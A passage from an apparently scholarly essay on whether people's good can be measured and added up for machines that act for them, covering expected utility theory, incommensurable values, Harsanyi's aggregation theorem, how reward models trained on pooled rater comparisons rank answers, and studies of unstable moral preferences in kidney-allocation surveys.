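The proof also shows how to find the numbers. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0. For every outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance *p* of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. This *p*, which the standard gamble method is meant to find, is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single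 chance of the best outcome. The person prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance.

Choices between lotteries are observable, at least in principle, so the theorem seems to refute the second premise, but whether it does depends on what *u* measures.

### Strength of good or attitude to risk?

Clara has a bad knee, but she can walk around town. An operation would either enable her to hike or leave her in a wheelchair. She is indifferent between having the operation and staying as she is when the chance of success is 80 per cent. If hiking has a utility of 1 and the wheelchair 0, walking around town therefore has a utility of 0.8 for her.

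On one reading, Clara's choices show how good each outcome is for her. Getting from the wheelchair to walking around town is a gain of 0.8, four times as large as the further gain of 0.2 from being able to hike. On another reading, walking around town is halfway between using the wheelchair and being able to hike, at 0.5, and Clara is cautious. Both readings fit all of her choices.

The two readings can lead to different decisions. Suppose Clara's operation has a 70 per cent chance of success. A machine that maximises the expected value of *u* declines it, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. A machine that maximises her expected good on the second reading orders the operation, because 0.7 is more than 0.5, even though Clara would refuse it.

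The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed this point against Harsanyi, who had used the theorem to defend utilitarianism. As Greaves explains their objection, squaring Clara's utilities gives 0, 0.64 and 1, which ranks the three outcomes in the same order. Only the original numbers, apart from the choice of zero and unit, have expected values that rank lotteries correctly, but Sen and Weymark see no reason why a measure of her good must have this property. Harsanyi replied, without really answering them, that anyone who bases social policy on these utilities but refuses to call them a measure of welfare is a utilitarian in camouflage.

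In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it gives a compelling reason to treat utility as more than ordinal. Broome also proposes supplementing the four axioms with information about how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. That would help settle how Clara's three outcomes are spaced, but someone would have to get that information from her without using lotteries.

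Greaves knows of very few ways to fix a scale of well-being without lotteries. One counts steps of pleasure, and another looks for pleasure's physical basis. A third adds up separate scores for aspects of life such as health, housing and education. This works only if the value of each aspect does not depend on the others. She finds that condition, which is much like additive independence, implausible for such a list.

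She herself thinks the dispute is largely about words. Everyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose a precise meaning for the word and did not confuse two quantities. Textbook writers made the same kind of choice for "mass" after relativity theory distinguished two quantities that the word could name.

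This is a good defence of Harsanyi, but a designer still has to choose a scale, and the choice can change which total is larger. By side length, two packages that are 2-metre cubes have a larger total than one that is a 3-metre cube (4 against 3). By volume, the single package is larger (27 against 16). Someone loading a van has a reason to go by volume. Likewise, the designer of a machine that acts for Clara under risk has a reason to use her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, because they reflect her caution. This reason no longer applies when her choice involves no risk, or when the machine weighs her gain against somebody else's.

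### Options that resist ranking

The theorem also assumes that Clara can rank all her options. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that this assumption, completeness, implies that all goods are comparable, and that continuity implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than another.

The best-known challenge to completeness comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example, in which a person can have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equally good, any small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it better than the musical one. That seems wrong as well. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two careers, it goes as follows:

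1. Law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law with a higher salary is better than law.
3. Law with a higher salary is not better than music.
4. Therefore law and music are not equally good either.

Options that stand in this relation are incommensurable in the encyclopedia's sense, and single numbers cannot represent them. If music gets 10, law must get 10 too, because any other number would rank one above the other. Law with a higher salary then scores above 10, and so above music. A careers program using these numbers would advise this person to choose law if it paid an extra hundred pounds a year.

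Some philosophers reply that one career is in fact better, or that the two are exactly equal, but nobody knows enough about them to say which. This is plausible for careers, since few people have tried both, but less so when someone knows the options well. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), doubt that further study or expert advice would ever reveal whether music is a higher art than sculpture.

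Others, including Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we count their hairs, and "better" may have borderline cases too. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, Broome treats a vague term as a set of precise meanings, or "sharpenings". A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Law might be better than music on some sharpenings and worse on others, while law with a higher salary is better than law without it on all of them. The first and third steps of the small-improvement argument are then not definitely true, so the conclusion does not follow.

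Broome used to support this view with what he called the collapsing principle: if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He has since accepted a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers any large country to any country that is not large when he plans a holiday, and otherwise does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. It is therefore definitely false that Ireland is better than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. By the principle, France is definitely better, which requires it to be definitely large. The same reasoning about China and France implies that France is definitely not large. Broome gave up the principle but not the view, which he now defends mainly as the best account of how people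 should choose in such cases.

James Griffin and Derek Parfit suggested instead that the options may be roughly equal. Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a prize. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, and neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet still need not be better than the Novelist, because comparisons between poets and novelists are imprecise. Parfit thought this imprecision would remain even if people knew all the facts and used perfectly clear concepts.

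Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that such a small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Her argument may prove too much, because similar reasoning implies that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed.

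Of these replies, only ignorance is compatible with each career having a single, exact utility. The others may still allow the careers to be compared.

### The apple and the holiday

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) criticises expected utility using a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which the choice is easy but the outcomes are hard to put numbers on. Someone can either take an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins her a free holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing. Tossing the coin is clearly reasonable, and it has the higher expected utility as long as the holiday is worth more than two apples.

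It also implies that, if every apple is worth the same, some number of apples should change her mind. If the holiday is worth 5,000 apples, the toss is worth 2,500, and she should accept 2,501 apples instead. But an offer of 100, 1,000 or 1,001 apples does not necessarily make the deal more appealing. Kolker and colleagues conclude that apples and holidays are not proportionally comparable, and that no method can assign relative utilities to all possible states.

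The case does not show this much. Nobody can eat 1,000 apples, so each extra apple may be worth less than the last. Suppose the first has a utility of 1 and each further apple adds half as much as the one before. The total never reaches 2, however many apples there are. If the holiday has a utility of 10, the toss is worth 5, which is more than any number of apples. These are ordinary utilities on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that two goods may both be measurable even if some amount of one is better than any amount of the other.

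Lowering the odds is a better way to test whether the holiday is infinitely more valuable than an apple. It is not if she prefers one apple to a one-in-a-million chance of Hawaii, and the case then does not count against continuity. With the utilities above, she should switch to the apple when the chance falls below 10 per cent. But she may have no definite switching point. If she cannot rank the apple against a 5 per cent chance of the holiday, and still cannot when the chance rises to 6 per cent, the case becomes another small-improvement argument, and the same replies are available. Kolker and colleagues' own program puts the holiday in a higher utility class, so no number of apples can outweigh it.

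### What a machine could compute

Each of these positions would allow a machine to calculate something about a single person:

| If this is right | A machine could compute |
|---|---|
| Only the order of outcomes has meaning | Which certain outcome is best for her, and which lottery is better when one offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level |
| Reports of pleasure, with judgements about time, give a scale | Her total pleasure over a day or a treatment, but nothing about other goods |
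| Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility represents only her preferences under risk | Which lottery she prefers, but not how much better one outcome is for her than another |
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility also measures her good | Which lottery is better for her, and how large one gain is relative to another |
| Hard comparisons are due to ignorance | An estimate of each utility, which better information could improve |
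| Hard comparisons are due to vagueness | One answer for each sharpening, and a definite answer where they all agree |
| Some options are roughly equal, on a par or incomparable | A partial ranking, which rules out any option that is worse than another |

An inexact value may still be enough to settle a decision. Suppose Mr. Smith's good depends only on his health and on not being deceived, with weights that add up to 1. If the weight on not being deceived is *w*, honesty scores *w* and lying scores 1 − *w*, so lying is better for him when *w* is below 0.5. If "better" is vague, and *w* can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 depending on how the word is made precise, lying is definitely better for him even though *w* has no exact value. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, neither option is definitely better, and knowing more about the two outcomes would not help the robot choose.

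## Can different people's utilities be added together?

Even if a machine has an exact utility scale for each person it serves, it can't add their utilities until somebody decides how a unit on one person's scale compares with a unit on another's.

A scheduling program, for example, has to choose one of four plans, W, X, Y or Z, for a day that Ann and Ben will spend together:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
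|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |

The program picks X. Now double all of Ann's utilities, to 2, 0.2, 0 and 0. She still likes W best and X second best, and she is still indifferent between X and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of W and a 90 per cent chance of Y. Every choice she would make is the same as before, but W now beats X by 2 to 1.2. Multiplying her utilities by anything above 1.11 is enough to change the winner. (Adding a constant to them has no effect, because it raises all four totals equally.)

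In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) makes the same point about doubling. He adds that writing preferences as utility functions makes the problem of comparing different people's utilities explicit but does not solve it.

### Robbins's objection

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no scientific test could supply the missing constant. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, quotes his claim that we have "no means of testing the magnitude of A's satisfaction" against B's. Robbins knew that people make such comparisons every day, but he took the fact that the comparisons vary by time and place as evidence that they are conventions.

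Robbins objected to a popular argument for redistributing income. An extra pound supposedly gives a rich person less satisfaction than it gives a poor person, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production does not suffer. Robbins replied that a rich man might get far more satisfaction from his money than a poor man would, and that nobody could check whether he did.

*Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with a passage in which even Bentham doubts that different people's happiness can be added together: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

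Willingness to pay and ratings can't reliably establish whether one person cares more than another. If Ann would pay £50 to get W instead of X, and Ben would pay £20 to get X instead of W, Ann may care more or she may just be richer. If they both rate their favourite plan 10 out of 10, their ratings may match only because the scale stops at 10.

From 1939, economists in a movement called the New Welfare Economics tried to do without such comparisons. A program that followed their approach could reject Y, because X is better for Ann and just as good for Ben. It could also reject Z, because W is better for Ann and no worse for Ben. But it couldn't choose between W and X, since each is better for one person and worse for the other.

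### Three ways to compare people

Harsanyi imagined an observer who has to choose a plan without knowing who they will be. The observer has an equal chance of living through the day as Ann, with Ann's tastes, or as Ben, with Ben's. If the observer's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, a single utility scale covers both lives. An observer who was indifferent between W and X would be treating one unit of Ann's utility as worth 1.11 units of Ben's.

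This shows what a comparison could be, but two observers may compare the same people differently. An observer with austere tastes might rate Ann's delight in W low, even while trying to imagine it from her side. Observers may also disagree about how to choose. As Greaves mentions, the philosopher John Rawls thought that people in such ignorance would reject the utilitarian formula and choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

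Harsanyi answered the first difficulty by arguing that people share a basic psychology. Ann and Ben have different tastes because their bodies and upbringings differ, but the same psychological laws connect those causes with what each feels. Two observers who knew enough about the laws and about Ann and Ben would therefore agree.

This argument is convincing for large differences. Someone who says that Ann's broken leg may hurt less than Ben's stubbed toe has to explain why two such similar nervous systems would respond so differently. The argument helps much less when a decision depends on whether one unit of Ann's utility is worth 1.0 or 1.2 units of Ben's. Experiments can't easily reduce this uncertainty either. In the colonoscopy study, an observer's estimates predicted the patients' own judgements fairly well, but the study could not have detected whether one patient's 8 felt like another's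 4.

A third response is to accept that such comparisons are ethical judgements. Health economists who assign 1 to a year of full health for everybody can say that everybody's year *should* count equally, without claiming that everybody enjoys health equally. Robbins could have agreed, since he regarded interpersonal comparisons as "essentially normative" and wanted economists to think hard about ethics. He objected only to presenting the results as science. On this view, however, the total no longer measures an amount of good that exists independently of the judgement, so anyone who uses it has to give moral reasons for the weights.

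### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi also tried to show that anyone who accepts a few plausible conditions has to evaluate outcomes by a sum. Greaves states the conditions for a fixed population and for lotteries over outcomes:

1. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse for each person satisfies them too.
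3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The third condition is a version of the Pareto principle. If all three hold, a weighted sum represents how good an outcome is overall:

V(o) = a₁u₁(o) + a₂u₂(o) + … + aₙuₙ(o)

Each uᵢ is a person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, and each weight aᵢ is positive.

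An example shows why. Let (4, 0) be an outcome that gives Ann a utility of 4 and Ben 0. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives each person an expected utility of 2, and so does getting (2, 2) for certain. By the third condition, the toss and the certain outcome are therefore equally good overall. By the first condition, the toss is worth the average of V(4, 0) and V(0, 4), so V(2, 2) must equal that average.

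The same reasoning works for any two outcomes and any odds. So V depends only on people's utilities, and it changes at a constant rate along the straight line between any two points. V is therefore a weighted sum of those utilities, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. The weights are positive because making one person better off and nobody worse off has to make things better overall.

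The first and third conditions are open to challenge. Someone who values equality may prefer (2, 2) to the toss, because the toss always leaves one person with nothing. Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the third condition. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the first condition. If there is only one dose of a medicine, giving it to Ann may be as good as giving it to Ben, yet tossing a coin for it seems better than either because it is fairer. Expected utility theory implies that the toss is exactly as good as handing the dose to one of them.

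### Is the result utilitarianism?

Sen and Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it establishes utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, whereas the sum in the theorem is of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which may partly reflect people's attitudes to risk, as Clara's choice about her knee illustrated.

If everyone is cautious, the theorem's sum can therefore be higher for an equal outcome than for an unequal one that contains more well-being. Someone who gives priority to the badly off might also prefer the equal outcome, but a utilitarian would prefer the one with more well-being.

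Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen thought neither this theorem nor Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem was properly about utilitarianism. They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse his critique without examining it further, while those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

Greaves defends Harsanyi's use of these utilities as a scale of well-being, but she concedes the separate objection that he established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism.

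### What the theorem leaves open about the weights

The three conditions rule out Y and Z, as the New Welfare Economics did, but they do not settle the choice between W and X. X wins if both weights are 1, but W wins if Ann's weight is 2. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012) therefore describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules.

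The sum can always be written without weights, but this doesn't help because the ranking stays the same. For example, if Ann's weight is 2, we can double her utilities and give her a weight of 1, which only makes the formula look impartial.

The weights may not be unique. If Ann and Ben always have the same preferences, any way of dividing the weight between them produces the same ranking. The theorem also applies to only one set of utility functions at a time, so it does not require Ann's weight to stay the same if Ben's tastes change. Mongin (1994) proves a similar theorem in a framework that covers many sets of utility functions, though he thinks several questions of interpretation remain unsettled.

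Other theorists get equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which swapping two people's positions does not change how good things are overall. But to apply this condition, we have to know when Ann is exactly as well off as Ben was before the swap, and Robbins said nobody could test that kind of comparison.

### Equal ranges or equal variances

A designer with no measured unit can still rescale everyone's utilities by the same rule. The simplest rule gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Ann's and Ben's utilities already have this form, so the designer adds them unchanged and selects X, by 1.1 to 1.0.

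Another rule is to make the variances equal. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. It is about 0.177 for Ann and 0.25 for Ben. Dividing each person's utilities by the square root of the variance (0.421 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben) gives both of them a variance of 1:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.38 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
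| Total | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

Now W wins.

The case for equal ranges is that moving anyone from their worst option to their best counts the same, so nobody gets extra weight by having unusually intense preferences or pretending to have them. The rule is also easy to explain, and it resembles the principle that everyone gets one vote.

Supporters of equal variances object that the range depends only on a person's two most extreme options. Every plan is either the best or the worst for Ben, while Ann cares a lot about only one of the four. If we draw two plans at random, allowing repeats, the average squared difference in utility is 0.5 for Ben and 0.35 for Ann. Equal ranges therefore give Ben more influence over a typical choice, and equal variances correct for this. A defender of equal ranges can answer that Ann might not enjoy W any more than Ben enjoys X. Equal variances would still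 count her gain as 2.38 and his as 2, only because she is nearly indifferent among the other plans.

Under both rules, options that nobody would choose can change the result. If we remove Z from the list and equalise the variances again, X wins by 2.34 to 2.22. Removing Z does not change the result under equal ranges, but adding a plan can. Suppose the program adds a fifth plan that is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Ben. Ben's range is now twice as large, so rescaling halves the differences between his utilities for the other plans, and W beats X by 1.5 to 1.1. Anyone who controls the list could therefore change the decision by adding or removing such options.

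Fixed reference points prevent such manipulation. Health economists use death and full health, whatever treatments they are comparing. For Ann and Ben's day out, a designer would have to choose which best and worst days to use, and these would be given values too.

Neither rule measures how much people have at stake. If W would spare Ann real distress while Ben only mildly prefers X, both rules remove that difference by rescaling. The rules are easier to defend as ethical judgements about fair influence than as estimates of anyone's good.

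### How pooled comparisons lose strength of preference

Developers of reward models usually pool comparisons from many raters without recording who made which. Suppose 100 raters compare two chatbot answers, A and B. A is better by 0.1 units of utility for 60 raters, and B is better by 1 unit for the other 40. If these utilities are on a common scale, A gives the first group 6 more units in total than B would, and B gives the second group 40 more than A would, so a utilitarian should favour B.

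If all the raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model then gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's. The data would be the same whether the 40 raters who prefer B gained 0.01 or 1,000 units of utility from it.

Raters who choose less consistently can reveal more about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to β times the difference between the rater's utilities for A and B, where β is larger for people who choose more consistently. With β at 1, the first group picks A 52 per cent of the time, while the second picks B 73 per cent of the time. A then wins 42 per cent of all comparisons, and the model favours B. With β at 20, A wins 53 per cent and the model favours A again. The ranking can therefore depend on how consistently raters choose, even if their utilities stay the same.

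### What reward models trained on mixed raters optimise

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model trained on the preferences of people who disagree ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematical identity behind this result to Ernst Zermelo.

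If Ann and Ben were the only raters, always answered consistently and split ties evenly, X would win 75 per cent of its comparisons, W 58 per cent, Y 50 per cent and Z 17 per cent. Ann's utility for X could be 0.001 or 0.999 without changing these figures. In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an option with the share of other options it beats. This is another normalisation rule, which developers adopt when they pool comparisons, even if they don't intend to.

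Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The trained chatbot therefore mentions the grants less often, which greatly harms the few students who need them.

The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant case violates this assumption because one group has an exceptional stake in one topic. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can recover the ranking by average utility for every possible population, even from unlimited pooled comparisons. They don't conclude that stronger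 preferences should always count for more, since catering to a group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility this can cost. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that each rater's choices follow the formula with β. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Writing D for (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is close to β/2 when β is large, they prove these bounds for unlimited data:

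| Method | Worst-case distortion | With β at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater and many possible answers | At least D | At least 2.5 |
| Standard reward model, when the chatbot may change freely | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | At most 6.4 |
| Standard reward model, when the chatbot must stay close to its starting point | Can grow exponentially with β | – |
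| Nash learning from human feedback | D | 2.5 |

Nash learning searches for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. It does not give each answer a score.

The bound for all methods comes from an example with a small, intense minority. In it, β is 5, and about 2.5 per cent of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. An advantage of 1 is 100 times as large as an advantage of 0.01, but it moves the probability of a choice only about 39 times as far from one half, because the formula flattens as the advantage grows. The two groups' preferences therefore cancel, and in every comparison each answer is chosen half the time. The special answer has an average utility of 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for each of the others, but the data do not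 show which answer is special.

These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less. But Gölz and colleagues assume that a common scale exists, so these losses are in addition to Robbins's problem.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest total utility. The paper treats an answer as a list of features and a person's utility as a weighted sum of them. It assumes that researchers can sample a very large population and ask about any contrast between features. The main version also assumes that everyone answers without error.

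Under these assumptions, the contrasts a person would approve of point, on average, in the direction of her weights. If many people each answer one random question, the average of the contrasts they approve of therefore points in the direction of the population's average weights. In the case of the 100 raters, questions about other features could show that the first 60 care mainly about things on which A and B hardly differ.

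This method recovers the strength of a preference only relative to the person's other preferences. Ge and colleagues scale everyone's vector of weights to the same length, because error-free answers cannot show whether one person cares twice as much as another about everything. If the possible answers are spread evenly in all directions, this gives everyone's utilities the same variance. The theorem therefore depends on a normalisation rule. The proof also requires a free choice of questions, which developers lack when their raters compare whatever answers a chatbot writes.

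One comparison per person cannot show how unequally the benefits are distributed. If half the population has exactly opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits the population evenly, whatever the weights are. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. A single question that asks whether the person *strongly* prefers one answer is also enough.

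Such information matters even to a developer who can calculate the total correctly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares ways of combining the preferences of 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers. Standard reward-model training harmed some of them, and the policy that maximised total utility also harmed some. Everyone could be guaranteed a minimum level of welfare, but raising that minimum lowered the average.

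## Do elicited answers reveal stable and complete values?

Every method of adding up elicited utilities assumes that people's answers reflect values they actually hold. But people often answer the same question differently a few days later. Suppose Dora takes part in a survey about scarce kidneys. On Monday she gives the only kidney to patient A. On Thursday she sees the same two patients and gives it to patient B. There are three main explanations:

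- **Noise.** Dora has a settled view, but on one of the two days she was tired or misread the screen. If researchers ask her often enough, her most frequent answer will show what she thinks.
- **A change of mind.** She thought about the case in between and now sees it differently. Averaging her answers would describe a view she has never held, so researchers have to decide which of her views counts.
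- **No settled value.** Before the survey, she had no view on how much a patient's children should count against years on the waiting list. She worked one out on Monday and a different one on Thursday. Asking again produces more answers, but there is no earlier value for them to reveal.

Random-utility models such as Bradley-Terry treat all three as noise.

### Preference reversals

The classic evidence that people may lack settled values comes from experiments with bets. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of bets with almost the same average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

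When students had to pick one bet from each pair to play, they often picked the safe one. When the same students had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they usually asked more for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet.

Random mistakes should produce reversals in both directions, but few students picked the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. It is also unlikely that so many people changed their minds in the same direction. A better explanation is that the question affects what people focus on. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts too little for the odds, while someone choosing between bets pays more attention to the odds. Slovic later called this the construction of preference, meaning that people form a preference as they answer.

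Despite the reversals, the students may have had settled preferences beforehand, which their choices reflected correctly and their prices distorted. Bleichrodt similarly attributes the gap between gambles and time trade-offs to biases that researchers might correct. But someone who takes this view needs a reason to trust one method over the other. A machine would rank the long shot first if it took its utilities from the students' prices, but the safe bet first if it took them from their choices.

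### Asking the same moral question again

Most projects that learn moral weights ask each question once, so they can't detect changes like Dora's. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in one study and 52 in another.

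When one patient had a clear advantage, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. In comparisons where people disagreed with each other, they departed from their own usual answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time on average. One of these comparisons was between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life and had one elderly dependent, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years and had no dependents. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six comparisons.

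Two surveys would disagree more often than these percentages suggest. If Dora departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time, the chance that her answers on two occasions differ is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24 per cent.

Slips probably explain little of this inconsistency. In the larger study, a message asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. Boerstler and colleagues found that people were less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. A random-utility model predicts this, because a small error can reverse a choice between similar scores. But someone who had never settled how to trade years of life against dependents would also waver most over such cases.

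The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, the predictions from two sessions with the same person matched for about 80 per cent of pairs. Some mismatch is inevitable when a model is fitted to only 60 answers. To measure it, the researchers repeated the exercise with an artificial respondent that always applied the same rules, and the predictions matched for about 89 per cent of pairs.

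Models of different people agreed on 73 per cent of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But each of these models drew on all of a person's sessions. Models fitted to single sessions would probably have agreed less across people, which would have widened the gap.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were an average of about 45 hours apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

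This study gives some evidence that the changes were not all noise. Models fitted to a person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers also divided people at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated comparisons and on how similar their models were from session to session. The 147 people who were steadier on both measures came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. The 153 who were less steady on both kept using many features and changed their relative importance from one session to the next.

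Keswani and colleagues point out that people may come to rely more on one feature because they are tired and looking for a short cut, or because practice has helped them work out what they care about. A designer should prefer the earlier answers in the first case and the later answers in the second. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

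### What instability does to a fitted model

Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any model can be. If Dora departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time on some kind of case, even a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong on 14 per cent of those cases.

Keswani and colleagues measured the effect with three kinds of model. When they trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least stable answers than for the group with the most stable. The gap was only 5 points for a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors than the individual models for every group.

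For the least steady people, prediction errors also tended to grow with the number of questions between the training answers and the answer being predicted. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used to train models. If these people were making random mistakes at a constant rate, an old model should predict their answers as well as a recent one. The trend therefore suggests that their views drifted, unless they became more careless as the study went on.

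Asking only easy questions would not solve the problem. Boerstler and colleagues note that hard comparisons reveal the most about where someone's preference switches from one option to the other. Nearly everyone would give a kidney to a patient who would gain 20 years of life rather than to an otherwise similar patient who would gain 5, so that choice shows little about how many extra years would make up for having no dependents.

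Pooling many people's answers averages out some individual wavering, but the pooled result can still be unstable. When respondents chose between an underweight and an obese patient, 52.9 per cent of all answers favoured the underweight patient. They departed from their own usual choice nearly 14 per cent of the time, so the majority could easily have favoured the obese patient in a survey on another day.

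### What weighted sums miss

Even stable answers may not fit the formula researchers use to explain them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each person discussed which features mattered and then talked through three comparisons.

Many interviewees described something like a weighted sum, and several gave patients points for each advantage. But when asked about the weights, they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. Their reasoning also included steps that a sum with one fixed weight per feature cannot reproduce.

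Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise gave unequal weight to equal changes in a feature. One participant, P18, cared whether a patient had dependents but not whether there were one or two. Suppose P18 treats the first dependent as worth five extra years of life and any others as worth nothing. A model that gives every dependent the same weight might assign each one 2.5 years. It would then rank a patient with two dependents above a patient with one dependent who would gain two more years of life, while P18 would choose the second patient.

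Others gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the case. Two people thought dependents should count only if the dependents or the patient were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

A designer who knows about such patterns can often add them to the model, for example with a separate feature for having any dependents at all. Some rules, though, do not correspond to any set of utilities. One participant looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients:

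| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

X beats Y, because their years are close and X has more dependents. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because their years, 18 and 10, are not close. X's utility would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's, which is impossible.

Some participants also cared about things other than a transplant's future benefits. They thought a patient's past crimes or drinking should count against them, or that it would be unfair to use features patients can't control. A designer could turn these views into utilities, but the participants had not expressed them as amounts of good.

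Four of the 20 people interviewed also changed their minds as they talked. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. This looks more like reasoning than noise, and a survey that recorded only the choices would not have shown it.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these patterns are, and people may not describe their own thinking accurately. Keswani and colleagues noticed that participants often confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

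### Priorities about the whole rule

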